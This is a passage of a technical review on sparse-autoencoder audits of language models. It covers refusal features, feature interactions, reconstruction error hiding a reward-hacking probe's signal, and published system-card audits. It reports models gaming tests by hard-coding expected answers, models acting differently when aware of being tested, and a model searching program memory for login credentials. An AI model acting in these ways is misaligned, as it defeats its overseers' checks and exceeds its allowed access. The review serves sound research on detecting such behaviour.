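Features that make up the same direction can have very different roles. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examined a milder kind of refusal, in which the small model Qwen3-1.7B declines a question it can't answer. These refusals nearly always open with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". The direction that separated them from wrong answers broke down into several features for tone, including hedging, official language, politeness and apology.

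Only one of these features was shown to start a refusal. When Kazei amplified it on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, the most likely next word became a refusal opening on all 30. An apology feature fired on 97 percent of refusals, but amplifying it to a comparable degree never produced an apology. The feature that started refusals fired on every refusal but also on 49 percent of wrong answers. Three other features separated refusals from wrong answers better, so a list of the top three by separation would have left it out.

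Even this feature didn't determine the whole response. Only about a third of the responses that opened like a refusal ended as one, and in the rest the model went on to answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its activations, led to about the same proportion of refusals. The feature seems to control the first word, and the model then continues from its own text.

Kazei's evidence comes from one small model and an SAE that explained only half of the variance in these activations. The SAE was also trained on the base version of the model rather than the chat version. Kazei leaves open whether this direction is the same as the one for safety refusals.

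### When only the combination matters

In all of these cases, an auditor could in principle describe refusal by adding up the contributions of single features. An interaction breaks this rule. For two features A and B and an outcome g, the interaction is

**I = g(both active) − g(only A) − g(only B) + g(neither)**

If the effects simply add, I is zero. Consider an invented model that refuses when exactly one of the two features is active.

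| A | B | Outcome | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Answers | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Refuses | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Refuses | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Answers | 0 |

Here I = 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. If the four combinations are equally common, A is active in half of the refusals and half of the answers, and so is B, so the difference in each feature's mean activation between refused and answered prompts is zero. Any ranking that compares these averages one feature at a time puts both features at the bottom, even though together they fully determine whether a prompt is refused.

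A linear probe that uses both features does no better. If A has weight v and B has weight w, the two refused prompts score v and w, and the two answered prompts score 0 and v + w. Both pairs of scores are centred on (v + w)/2, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights. The refusal direction r also omits the pair, because both features have zero weight in the sum.

Interventions can reveal features that don't show up in the averages. Ablating A changes the outcome every time A is active. It turns a refusal into an answer when B is inactive and an answer into a refusal when B is active, so an auditor who averages the signed effects gets zero. An auditor who averages the sizes of the effects, or examines prompts one by one, will notice both features.

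The example also depends on each feature firing half the time, and SAE features usually fire much less often. If A and B fire independently, each on 5 percent of prompts, they fire together on only 0.25 percent. A still fires in half of the refusals, but in just 0.3 percent of the answers, because almost all answers come from prompts where neither feature fires. Both features therefore rank near the top. Such interactions are hardest to see when the features are common in the auditor's prompts, which can happen if the auditor selected prompts about a narrow topic.

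Many plausible interactions make the individual features correlate with refusal, even when those features are common. If the model refuses only when features A and B are both active, A is active in all of the refusals but only a third of the answers. An auditor would list both features and miss only that neither is enough alone to cause a refusal.

A later layer may also compute the combination as a single feature. In the example, one neuron could compute A − B and another B − A, with negative values set to zero. Their sum is 1 when exactly one feature is active and 0 otherwise. If the layer writes this sum into the residual stream along a new direction, an SAE trained there could learn one feature that perfectly separates refusals from answers.

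The model's final step, from activation to next-token scores, is almost linear, so a decision to begin with a refusal must take a nearly additive form by then. An auditor who examines an early layer can miss the decision if it still depends on an interaction between features, but should be able to find it in a later layer. This helps less when the refusal emerges halfway through an answer, or when the auditor wants to know why the model decided to refuse.

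### Interactions and dormant features in refusal

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, looked for interactions among refusal features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used a factorization machine, a type of classifier that adds a term for every pair of features to an ordinary weighted sum:

**score = w₀ + Σ wᵢfᵢ + Σ (vᵢ·vⱼ)fᵢfⱼ, with the last sum over all pairs**

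Each feature has a weight wᵢ and a short vector vᵢ, here of 20 numbers, and the dot product of two features' vectors sets the strength of their interaction. For a dictionary of 32,768 features, this means fitting 655,360 numbers for the interactions instead of one for each of about 537 million pairs. The machine can also solve the two-feature example, with weights of 1 for A and B and an interaction of −2.

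Prakash and colleagues used the factorization machine's fitted vectors to find features related to a set they already knew to influence refusal. On the Llama model, they compared these features with ones chosen by their weights in a linear probe. The probe's features affected refusal on 101 of 861 harmful prompts, far fewer than the factorization machine's features did. They conclude that refusal features interact in a fundamentally non-linear way.

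The comparison supports this conclusion less firmly than it appears to. The factorization machine's list started from features already known to matter, while the linear probe's list apparently didn't, so the starting point may explain some of the difference. The researchers also trained the factorization machine to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, not refusals from answers, so its pair terms may describe how features combine in harmful requests rather than what makes the model refuse. The result is evidence that looking at pairs of features can reveal relevant ones that a linear ranking misses, but it doesn't measure how much of refusal depends on interactions.

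The researchers also found that many of the features their search had marked as critical, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, had zero strength on the prompts where they seemed to matter when the model ran normally. Ablating an inactive feature should change nothing, but when the researchers left these features out of the ablated set, Llama went back to refusing about 230 of the prompts and Gemma about 180. They infer that suppressing earlier features causes the inactive ones to switch on and take over.

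Such a backup would make tests of single features misleading. Suppose A normally triggers refusal and B fires only if A is missing. Ablating A activates B, so the model still refuses. Because B is otherwise inactive, ablating it alone has no effect, and attribution with a baseline of zero also misses it. Both features score zero in these ablation tests, although ablating both would stop the refusal. This is a more serious problem than the redundancy that Diera and Scherp inferred, in which the duplicate features were active and a longer list could have included them.

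It is less clear that the dormant features are real backups. In Llama, 74 percent of them became active on chat-format tokens, and about 97 percent of those did so on the marker that opens every text. These models process text from left to right, so a feature that activates at the opening marker is responding to the ablation and can't have detected anything harmful in the request that follows. It may still affect refusal, because the model uses information from the marker when it processes later tokens. In Gemma, the opening marker accounted for only 16 percent of the activity and the rest was spread over other tokens, so a backup that responds to the request is more plausible there.

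### How much do pairs add?

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured the size of interactions directly. They switched different subsets of 16 features on and off and recorded the model's response to each. They then fitted one model that added up single-feature effects and another that also had a term for each of the 120 pairs. The error of each fitted model is the share of the variation in the response that it leaves unexplained. In the two-feature example, this share would be 1 with single-feature effects alone and 0 with the pair term included.

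Ma and colleagues found their largest interactions between features in a steering experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. The experiment used 16 features, each in a different layer, from earlier work on steering the model to do better on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. They tested 1,024 of the 65,536 possible combinations on 1,400 questions, fitted their predictive models to half of the tested combinations and predicted the results for the other half.

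| Terms included | Unexplained share | Rank correlation with actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Single features and pairs | 0.39 | 0.78 |

An auditor who knew each feature's individual effect could therefore have predicted only about a third of the variation. Including interactions between pairs of features helped a lot but left 39% unexplained. Interactions among three or more features may account for some of that, but so may estimation error, because the researchers fitted 137 coefficients to 512 combinations.

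Interactions were much smaller in their main experiments, which tested six simple behaviours, such as matching verbs to subjects and recalling facts, in three models. In these experiments, they removed features that were already active in a single activation instead of adding new directions. Single-feature effects left only about 2% to 8% of the variation unexplained. Including pairs of features improved the predictions in all 18 settings, but only raised the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996.

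Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap. The steering experiment changed 16 layers, so additions at early layers then passed through later layers that had also been changed. It also measured accuracy, which changes only when the model's answer to a question changes. The main experiments are probably more informative about unsteered activations, and they suggest that adding up the effects of single features usually predicts their combined effect well.

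This is partly due to the SAEs. When Ma and colleagues divided the same activity among randomly rotated directions instead of SAE features, single effects left more unexplained in all 18 settings. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the unexplained share was 0.12 with the rotated directions and 0.02 with the SAE features.

The unexplained share also fell from early to late layers in eight of nine comparisons, for example from 0.28 to 0.09 for factual recall in Llama. We would expect this if later layers turn combinations of features into single features. But the share usually fell for the rotated directions too, so part of the decline comes from having fewer layers left to run.

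None of these behaviours was refusal. In the main experiments, the 16 features were the most strongly active ones on each prompt. The small interactions among them don't rule out larger ones among weak features, or between weak and strong features.

### Building interactions into the dictionary

A different approach is to give the SAE itself a way to represent combinations. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, kept the usual encoder but added products of features to the reconstruction:

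**h ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ + λ₂ Σ fᵢfⱼpᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ fᵢfⱼfₖqᵢⱼₖ**

The extra sums run over pairs and triples of features. Each pair has a direction pᵢⱼ that contributes only when both features are active, and each triple has a similar direction qᵢⱼₖ. The learned weights λ₂ and λ₃ control how much these terms count. As in a factorization machine, the directions for pairs and triples share a small set of parameters. For GPT-2 small, adding these terms made the SAE only about 3 percent larger.

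The main example for PolySAE is the word "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE can give the company its own feature, which hides its connection to "star" and "coffee". Or it can activate separate "star" and "coffee" features, which doesn't distinguish the company from a text that mentions both. PolySAE represents the company as the product of those two features.

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAEs with ordinary SAEs in four language models, using three encoder cutoffs. The two types had similar reconstruction quality. Classifiers limited to one feature scored about 8 F1 points higher on average with PolySAEs, though the gain was about 12 points for GPT-2 small and only 3 for Gemma-2-2B, the largest model tested. The strength of a pair's interaction barely correlated (0.06) with how often the two features fired together, so the pair terms weren't just capturing how often features co-occur.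 GPT-4o-mini rated 12 percent of 70,000 pairs as highly interpretable.

PolySAE also did better than an ordinary SAE on 21 of 27 concepts in a steering test. The researchers added the directions for two features, such as "Canada" and "oil", and measured how much the model's ranking of a related word rose. They did not add the pair's own direction, so the test shows that PolySAE learned better features but does not show that the pair terms control behaviour.

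PolySAE also covers only some of the relevant interactions. Its product terms describe how features combine to form an activation, including combinations computed by earlier layers. They don't describe how later layers respond to features, which Ma and colleagues measured. That response can be non-linear even if the activation is exactly a sum of features.

An auditor using PolySAE would also have to rank pairs of features. An ordinary SAE might learn a single, high-ranking feature for "exactly one of A and B" at a layer where the model has computed it. PolySAE could represent the same information with A, B and a pair term, and a report that listed only features would omit the combination. In the GPT-2 PolySAE, 292,361 pairs had more than a negligible interaction. Koromilas and colleagues tested no model above 2 billion parameters and report no experiment on refusal.

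### A stable group of about 800 features

The best evidence on where refusal features fall in a ranking comes from Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* They ranked the roughly 16,000 features of an SAE for the chat version of Gemma-2-9B by alignment with a refusal direction, separately for three sets of prompts. Of the features that reached the top 800 in any ranking, 671 did so in all three, 131 in two and 125 in only one. So for most of these features, a place in the top 800 doesn't depend on which prompts an auditor uses.

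The researchers also measured how well each feature separated refused prompts from answered ones. They took the difference in the feature's mean strength between the two groups and divided it by the feature's standard deviation.

| Rank | Average separation |
|---|---|
| 1–50 | 0.526 |
| 1–800 | 0.126 |
| 2,401–3,200 | 0.014 |

The average separation for ranks 51 to 800, calculated from the first two rows, is about 0.10. These 750 features are individually weak, but their separations add up to nearly three times the total for the top 50. Features ranked 2,401 to 3,200 have, on average, about a seventh of the separation of those ranked 51 to 800.

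No single feature had much influence on refusal. Ablating the most strongly aligned one changed refusal on at most 4 percent of prompts, and the average effect of ablating one top-ranked feature was below 0.2 percent. Ablating the top 800 together changed about 16 percent. Ablating 1,600 random features changed between 1 and 2 percent, so the effect of the top 800 doesn't come merely from disturbing many features at once.

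This is good evidence that refusal is distributed. Even a list of the top 100 features would leave out most of the group. But the features don't have to interact to produce the joint effect. If each of the 800 features had an effect of 0.02 percent, their effects would add up to the full 16 percent.

The same results suggest that refusal is not hidden among the lowest-ranked features. The 800 features are the top 5 percent of the dictionary, and the ranking identifies them consistently. An auditor who extended the list from 100 to 800 features would recover much of what the shorter list omitted, but extending it from 2,400 to 3,200 would add features that barely distinguish refusals from answers.

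The evidence against a role for low-ranked features has gaps, however. Features that separate the prompts well but in opposite directions could cancel out, leaving an average separation near zero. The ranking also seems to use signed alignment, which would put features that push against refusal at the bottom, far below the ranks in the table. Ablation couldn't resolve this, because only 31 percent of the model's responses were still coherent after the researchers removed the top 3,200 features.

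More importantly, both measurements assess each feature separately. In the two-feature example, A and B would have zero separation, and neither would add anything to the refusal direction used for the ranking. Features like these could be anywhere in the list. Luo and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against a large additive signal in the part of the tail they measured, but their method couldn't have detected a signal that exists only in combinations. Checking every pair would take about 320,000 tests for the top 800 features and more than 130 million for the whole dictionary.

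Even the 800 features don't account for the whole refusal direction. Their best combination had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with it, which corresponds to 56 percent of its squared length. The other 44 percent may come from lower-ranked features or from the reconstruction error. Joad and colleagues got a closer match with their top-ranked features in the same model, probably in part because they compared harmful prompts with benign ones, and features for harmful topics help to describe that difference. Luo and colleagues compared harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered, which removes much of the difference in topic and leaves something closer to the decision to refuse.

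## How much of a safety signal lies in the part the autoencoder fails to explain?

An auditor can find low-ranked features by reading further down the list, but no list of features covers the reconstruction error. This matters because the error is far from random noise, and in at least one case it contains most of a safety probe's margin.

### Linear and non-linear error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They used linear regression to predict each SAE's reconstruction error from its input activation, fitting the regressions on 150,000 of about 247,000 activations from general text and testing them on the rest.

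The first regression predicted only the size of the error (its squared length) and explained between 70 and 95 percent of the variation, often more than 90. A weighted sum of the activation's entries can therefore predict which tokens an SAE will reconstruct badly. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so a larger SAE may not help much with a passage that a smaller one reconstructs badly.

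The second regression predicted the whole error vector and typically explained about half of the error, with a range of 15 to 72 percent. It learned more than to correct the length of the Gemma reconstructions, which were about 10 percent shorter than the original activations. If it had learned only that, its predictions would have pointed in almost the same direction as the activations, but the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

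This second regression also defines the split between linear and non-linear error. Leaving out a constant,

**e = Bh + n**

where B is the matrix that predicts the error best, Bh is the linear error and n is the non-linear error, which is whatever the regression couldn't predict.

Two invented SAEs show how linear and nonlinear error could arise. The first has no feature for a concept with direction u, and nothing else overlaps with u. Its error contains (u·h)u on every input, which is a linear function of the activation h. The second SAE has the right feature, but its encoder sets the feature to zero whenever its strength is below 1. Its error grows with the concept's strength up to the cutoff and then drops to zero, which no linear function can reproduce.

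Engels and colleagues propose a similar account for real SAEs, in which the linear error consists mostly of features the dictionary hasn't learned, plus dense components that no short list of features could represent. The non-linear error would consist mostly of mistakes the SAE makes with the features it has, such as getting a feature's direction or strength wrong.

They tested this account on artificial activations whose features they knew. They added known amounts of noise to imitate the dense components and the SAE's own mistakes, and their estimates of the two correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the true amounts. The method didn't work on sums of random vectors, so it depends on how closely the artificial activations resemble real ones.

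Tests on real errors gave similar results, but the differences were small. A new SAE trained on the linear error left 54 percent of that error's variance unexplained, compared with 59 percent for one trained on the non-linear error. The features learned from the linear error also scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability. Both differences are consistent with the linear error containing more unlearned features than the non-linear error.

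Larger dictionaries and better encoders may not remove the non-linear error. Engels and colleagues found that in the middle layers it stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, when the number of active features was held fixed. They also replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of features. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but left the non-linear part almost unchanged, so poor feature selection doesn't seem to explain most of the non-linear error. The search could use only as many features as the original encoder, so it couldn't undo losses caused by that limit.

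*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports the idea that unlearned features make up much of the linear error. It compares general-purpose SAEs for Gemma-2-9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. The specialised SAEs left a smaller error, and a linear regression could predict less of it. Training on clinical text had apparently let the SAEs learn some of the features that had been part of the linear error, and the remaining error was mostly non-linear.

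None of these results concerns a safety question. The percentages are averages over thousands of dimensions, measured on text that nobody had labelled as honest or deceptive. In Gemma-2-9B, a direction that separates lies from honest answers is one direction in a space of 3,584 dimensions. An SAE could reconstruct it perfectly or miss it completely without visibly changing the average. For a probe with direction w, the error contributes

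**w·e = w·(Bh) + w·n**

and either term could be large or close to zero whatever the overall percentages are. Predictability isn't a sign of importance either. The SAE's error is the activation minus a function of the activation, so in principle anyone who knows the activation can predict all of it. A high score for a linear regression means only that the SAE tends to fail in a consistent way.

### A probe with most of its margin in the error

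Testing whether the error contains a safety signal requires choosing a probe and measuring its margin in the error. Tiwari and colleagues did this as a side experiment to their work on truth probes. To detect reward hacking, they used a probe that Taufeeque and colleagues had released for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The probe uses the layer 20 activation from the last token the model generates. The hacked programs contained the expected answers to the tests shown to the model, so they passed those tests but failed hidden ones.

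Tiwari and colleagues applied the probe to the full activation, the reconstruction from a public SAE, and the error. They also used the activation-aware method from their truth-probe experiment to find the 50 features that best reproduced the probe's score, then ablated them.

| | Full activation | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's margin | 3.84 | 1.00 | 2.84 |
| Share of the margin | 100% | 26% | 74% |
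| Predictions flipped by ablating 50 features | 2.1% | 32.7% | not applicable |

Removing these 50 features changed almost a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction but almost none on the full activation, so an auditor who worked only with the reconstruction would overestimate their importance to the probe. Ablating more features from the full activation had little additional effect. The share of flipped predictions peaked at 4.5 percent with 100 features and then fell back to about 2 percent. Features chosen for their alignment with the probe gave the same pattern, with about a third of predictions flipped on the reconstruction and almost none on the full activation.

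The flips largely follow from the split, so they do not independently confirm it. For instance, removing features that contribute 0.8 to the margin would lower a typical reconstruction's margin from 1.00 to 0.20, where many predictions would be close to changing. The same removal would leave the full activation with a large margin of 3.04.

The 74 percent figure could also overstate how much useful information the error contains. Part of a margin can be a constant that is the same for honest and hacked programs. Such a constant would count towards the error's 2.84 without helping the probe tell the programs apart. Measuring how well w·e alone separates the two kinds of program would test this, but the published results give only margins and flip rates.

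The SAE was also a poor match for the task. The Qwen Team trained its Qwen3-8B SAEs on the base model's activations, using text from that model's pretraining data (*Qwen-Scope*, 2026), but the probe was applied to the chat model at the end of programs. In experiments by Kissane and colleagues, the SAE's training text made a large difference for the refusal direction, so an SAE trained on chat conversations and code might also keep more of the reward-hacking signal.

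Tiwari and colleagues call the experiment a boundary case. They conclude that researchers should check whether an SAE's features contain a probe's signal before drawing causal conclusions from ablating them.

### Is 74 percent more than we would expect?

If an SAE fails to explain 74 percent of an activation's variance, it is no surprise that 74 percent of a probe's margin is missing as well. The loss is more worrying if the SAE explains most of the variance, because the usual quality score, variance explained, would not show it.

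Tiwari and colleagues don't report how much of the variance this SAE leaves in the error, but Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured it for SAEs from the same release at three other layers. The table shows their results. The release has two SAEs for each layer, one that keeps 50 features per token and one that keeps 100.

| Layer | 50 features kept | 100 features kept |
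|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24% | 21% |
| 18 | 33% | 28% |
| 30 | 28% | 24% |

At layer 18, the closest to the probe's layer, the error contains 28 to 33 percent of the variance, which is less than half its share of the probe's margin.

The error's share of the variance isn't directly comparable to its share of a probe's margin, because variance is based on squared lengths and a margin isn't. If an SAE shrank every activation by a fraction s, the error would contain a share s of every margin but only s² of the variance, so a variance share of 33 percent would correspond to a margin share of 57 percent. If the SAE instead kept some directions perfectly and dropped all the others, the same variance share would correspond to an average margin share of about 33 percent for a probe that pointed along a typical difference between two activations.

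The measured 74 percent is higher than either estimate. The lower estimate is probably more realistic, since the higher one assumes that the SAE shrinks activations by 57 percent, and Engels and colleagues found that Gemma reconstructions were only about 10 percent too short. The error therefore seems to contain more of this probe's margin than its size would suggest. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Delisle and Tan used the base model and Wikipedia text, and the same SAEs may leave more variance unexplained on code from the chat model.

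The comparison matters because auditors often have only a general quality score. Nothing in SAE training makes the error contain the same share of every signal, so an SAE that explains 70 percent of the variance may keep more or less than 70 percent of a safety signal. In the invented example with twenty weak features, the error accounted for 2.3 percent of the squared strength but 75 percent of the change in the probe's margin.

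Even the variance score itself can mislead, as Delisle and Tan show. In many language models, a few entries of the activation become enormous at certain tokens, often the first one in a text. These massive activations lie mostly along one direction, which can account for nearly all of the variance. If that direction's share of the variance is p, then

**unexplained share = p × (unexplained share along that direction) + (1 − p) × (unexplained share elsewhere)**

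An SAE can reconstruct one dominant direction almost perfectly, which makes the first term close to zero. The second term is small whenever p is close to 1, even if the SAE reconstructs everything else badly. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The unexplained fraction was about 890 times larger outside the dominant direction than overall.

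The figures in the table above exclude the most extreme activations, about 0.8 percent of the total at layer 18. Including them lowers the unexplained variance from 33 to 23 percent for the layer-18 SAE that keeps 50 features. The Qwen Team excluded extreme activations when training the SAEs and observed that these activations mostly occur at the first token. The probe reads the last token, so the figures that exclude extreme activations are the better comparison.

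Two further results suggest that reconstruction quality is a weak guide to what an auditor can learn from the features. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares SAEs for Qwen3-8B that differ in how the encoder scores features. The variance they explained differed by at most 0.4 percent, but a classifier limited to one feature scored 0.667 with the standard encoder and more than 0.8 with either alternative. For each of three simple behaviours, Ma and colleagues pooled 1,800 measurements from six SAEs for a small Gemma 3 model. They checked whether a larger error went with worse predictions of which way a group of features would push the model's answer. The correlations were between −0.11 and −0.01, so a larger error didn't make the predictions worse.

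### Traces of fine-tuning data

One probe on one SAE is not enough to support a general claim, and the result for Tiwari and colleagues' truth probe was quite different. The Gemma SAE used with that probe left about 21 percent of the activation unexplained, not much less than the Qwen SAEs did. Yet ablating only 16 of the SAE's features considerably changed the probe's margin on the full activation. So the share of a signal in the error can vary widely across probes and SAEs.

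The broadest evidence comes from *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (ICML 2026), which studies a privacy problem called membership inference. This means working out whether a particular document was in a model's training data, in this case its fine-tuning data. The researchers split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the error, and trained a separate detector on each.

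In controlled experiments on Pythia models, detectors did worse on reconstructions than on full activations, and detectors trained on the error recovered much of the lost performance. The researchers then compared detectors in ten combinations of model and SAE, covering six families of model architecture. In all ten, detectors did better on the error than on the reconstruction. Simple differences between documents, such as their length or the words they contained, didn't explain the pattern, and detectors trained on shuffled labels didn't reproduce it.

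The memorisation experiment measures something different from the reward-hacking experiment. Tiwari and colleagues kept the probe fixed and divided its margin between the reconstruction and the error, so the two shares had to add up to 100 percent. The memorisation researchers trained new detectors separately on each part of the activation, which could use any information there. The same evidence can be present in both parts, so a strong detector on the error doesn't imply that the reconstruction has lost all of it.

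The result is plausible, because a feature that helps identify one document is useful on very few tokens, and SAEs tend not to learn features that rare. If the researchers used SAEs trained before the fine-tuning, those SAEs also could not have learned what the fine-tuning added. Both problems may apply to some safety signals. A habit that a model picks up late in training and rarely shows would be hard for an existing SAE to represent.

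The study is about memorisation, so it doesn't show that lies or harmful intentions leave the same kind of trace. But the error was the better source in a variety of models, which makes it less likely that the reward-hacking result was a peculiarity of one SAE. The finding is also directly useful in audits, because an auditor checking whether a developer trained a model on the questions in a safety test could miss evidence that was still in the activations if they looked only at SAE features.

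### Does the model use what is in the error?

A signal in the error may have no effect on what the model does. Tiwari and colleagues' experiment can't show whether it does, because they counted changes in the reward-hacking probe's predictions rather than in the programs the model wrote.

The model uses the error as a whole. When Engels and colleagues replaced activations in Gemma-2-9B with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model predicted the next token less accurately. Adding back either the linear or the non-linear error recovered some of the lost accuracy, roughly in proportion to the size of the part added. The non-linear error therefore contributes to the model's predictions. But these results are averages over ordinary text, so they provide little evidence about any particular decision.

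*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Its SAE's reconstructions gave better next-token predictions than the original activations. The error was mostly orthogonal to the gradient of the model's prediction, and the reconstruction was more closely aligned with that gradient than the original activation was, so the SAE had apparently kept what mattered for the prediction and discarded much of the rest.

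But error at right angles to the gradient can still affect the output, because the gradient describes only very small changes and removing the entire error is a large one. The researchers found that the improvement in predictions came from removing the part at right angles, so that part must have been affecting the output. Better predictions on average could also hide the loss of a rare signal. If an SAE discarded the information that a model was gaming its tests, the model's predictions for most tokens might be no worse.

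Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that the autoencoder's error can carry enough information to sustain particular behaviours even when the features associated with them are held fixed.

Nobody has yet shown this for the reward-hacking signal. One could test it by removing the probe's direction from the error alone, leaving the features as they are, and checking whether the model still writes programs that game the tests. If the model stopped doing so, an audit based on features would have missed part of the cause. If its behavior didn't change, the 74 percent would be useful for detecting reward hacking but not for explaining it.

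### SAEs that lose little

Some SAEs preserve a model's behaviour very well. *Size Doesn't Matter* used SAEs for layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, the same model as in the reward-hacking experiment and almost the same layer. They scored about 0.98 for how closely the model's predictions matched its original ones and 0.99 for the accuracy of those predictions, where 1 means that the SAE leaves the model's output unchanged.

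These scores don't rule out a serious loss of safety-relevant information. As Engels and colleagues describe, tests of this kind usually compare the damage from replacing an activation with the SAE's reconstruction to the damage from deleting the activation. Deletion does so much damage that a reconstruction can lose a fair amount of information and still score 0.99. The scores are also averages over many tokens, most of which involve no safety-relevant decision. An SAE could therefore score 0.99 and still lose most of a reward-hacking probe's margin, although nobody has tested that probe on these SAEs.

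Image inspection provides more direct evidence of a small loss. De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026), in *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, worked with a system that finds defects in photographs by comparing small patches of each image with patches from normal examples. They trained SAEs on the differences between the patches, with only 64 features per SAE and at most four active on a patch. The system's average AUROC over 40 image categories was 0.8724 with the SAEs' error included and 0.8368 without it, so leaving out the error reduced the system's advantage over guessing by about a tenth.

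Moustafa and colleagues also found a small loss in their deception experiments on Gemma-2-27B when the probes had suitable training examples. Together with the truth probe, these cases rule out the idea that SAEs routinely leave safety signals in the error.

In the image and deception studies, though, the researchers had examples of what they wanted to detect. De Santis and colleagues trained their SAEs on images that included defects, and they kept the error when editing features because it might contain information about defects that those images didn't show. The same concern applies to language models. Smith and colleagues found that probes for harmful intent lost almost no performance on familiar prompts when applied to reconstructions, but lost noticeably more on unfamiliar ones. A small loss on known kinds of deception is therefore weak evidence that an SAE would keep the signal of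 a new kind.

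## Which reporting habits hide information in published audits?

AI developers publish much of their evidence about a model's internals in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model and describe how the company tested it. These reports usually discuss a handful of features out of hundreds of thousands or millions. How much a reader can learn about the rest depends on how the auditors ranked the features, how far down the list they looked, and what they disclosed about the others.

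### What published audits disclose

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) includes an audit of the model's internals before release, the first for a frontier model as far as the company knew. Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version of the model from partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. To compare an early version with the final one, it averaged each feature's strength over tokens for each set of test prompts and ranked the features by how much the average had risen. It published the top ten for six sets of prompts. A language model wrote most of the labels, and asterisks mark those that people wrote.

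One feature is numbered 1,016,802, so the dictionary probably contains more than a million features, and a list of ten covers at most about one in 100,000. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, four of the top ten were features of little interest, about document formatting, code or fragments of words. But the first was "Fake or suspicious content" and the ninth was "Machine-generated text". These and similar features led Anthropic to investigate evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it.

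Anthropic tested this suspicion by suppressing ten features related to fiction or fakery, one at a time, along with four directions computed from contrasting prompts. Without this steering, the model misbehaved in none of 100 tempting scenarios. Suppressing some of these features or directions raised the rate to between 1 and 9 percent. Suppressing ten random features to the same degree left it at zero, which is good evidence that the chosen features mattered.

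Only four of the ten suppressed features came from the comparison of model versions. Anthropic found the other six through methods such as checking which features fired when the model wrote that it was being tested. None of the six appears in the published top-ten lists, but suppressing any of them reduced the model's mentions of tests more than suppressing random features did. The lists therefore omitted relevant features, which the auditors found because they already knew what to look for.

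In the audit's main negative finding, Anthropic reports that its comparison turned up no features related to deception or secrecy. It warns that this doesn't rule out strategic deception, and the warning is justified. A deception feature would not appear in a ranking by change if it was equally active in both versions. A feature that fired rarely would also be missing, because averaging dilutes its activity. Features labelled "deception" can also stay inactive during lies, as they did in most of the *Secret Hitler* games.

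Anthropic's later work also casts doubt on using activation changes to identify which features cause a behavior. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had difficulty finding a clear correlation between how much a feature's activation shifted during post-training and the effect of steering with that feature. The effects of individual features also often changed during training.

The Mythos Preview audit started from a list of concepts. Anthropic flagged a training transcript if the highest strength of a feature matching one of those concepts was in the top 1 percent relative to a reference set. Using the maximum avoids the dilution that averaging causes. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. Anthropic discarded groups in which a feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception, and staff reviewed the most concerning of the rest.

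A threshold like this flags about 1 percent of ordinary transcripts for each feature, so 100 independent features would together flag about 63 percent of them. Some filtering is therefore unavoidable, and the filters largely determine what people see. Anthropic describes three of the flagged episodes and notes there were many more, but its account of the method doesn't give the number of features or flagged transcripts. Readers therefore know the method can find real misbehaviour but can't estimate how much it misses.

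Other published work uses longer lists. OpenAI's attribution ranking kept 100 features out of about two million, and an informal replication of OpenAI's research on misaligned models kept 200 out of 131,072. For the replication, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice, measured how average activations differed from those of the original models, and selected the features whose directions aligned best with the difference. They inspected all 200 with the help of automatic labels and steering scores, and described ten for each model. Setting those ten to zero greatly reduced misaligned answers but didn't eliminate them, so other features or the reconstruction error must also have contributed.

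| Audit | How the auditors chose features | What they showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Rise in average activation | Top 10 for each of six prompt sets |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Match to listed concepts, then highest activation | Three flagged training episodes |
| OpenAI's misaligned model | Difference in attribution | Effects of the top 100, one feature in detail |
| Open-model replication | Alignment with the change in average activation | Ten features per model, from the top 200 |

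Short lists save a lot of work. Testing every feature in a dictionary of one million on the 100 scenarios that Anthropic used would take 100 million responses, and someone would still have to interpret the results. A short list is also enough to support a positive claim. If suppressing a feature makes a model misbehave and suppressing random ones doesn't, the finding holds regardless of what the other features do. But a claim that a model shows no sign of deception depends on the features that nobody examined.

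Summaries leave out even more of the evidence. In the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says in one sentence that, according to its interpretability analyses, the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. The detailed evidence for the earlier Mythos Preview was mixed. In one case, features for security risks and unsafe code fired when the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials, but Anthropic found no clear evidence that the model knew its actions were wrong, as opposed to risky. The evidence for Mythos 5 may be stronger, but readers can't tell from the summary alone.

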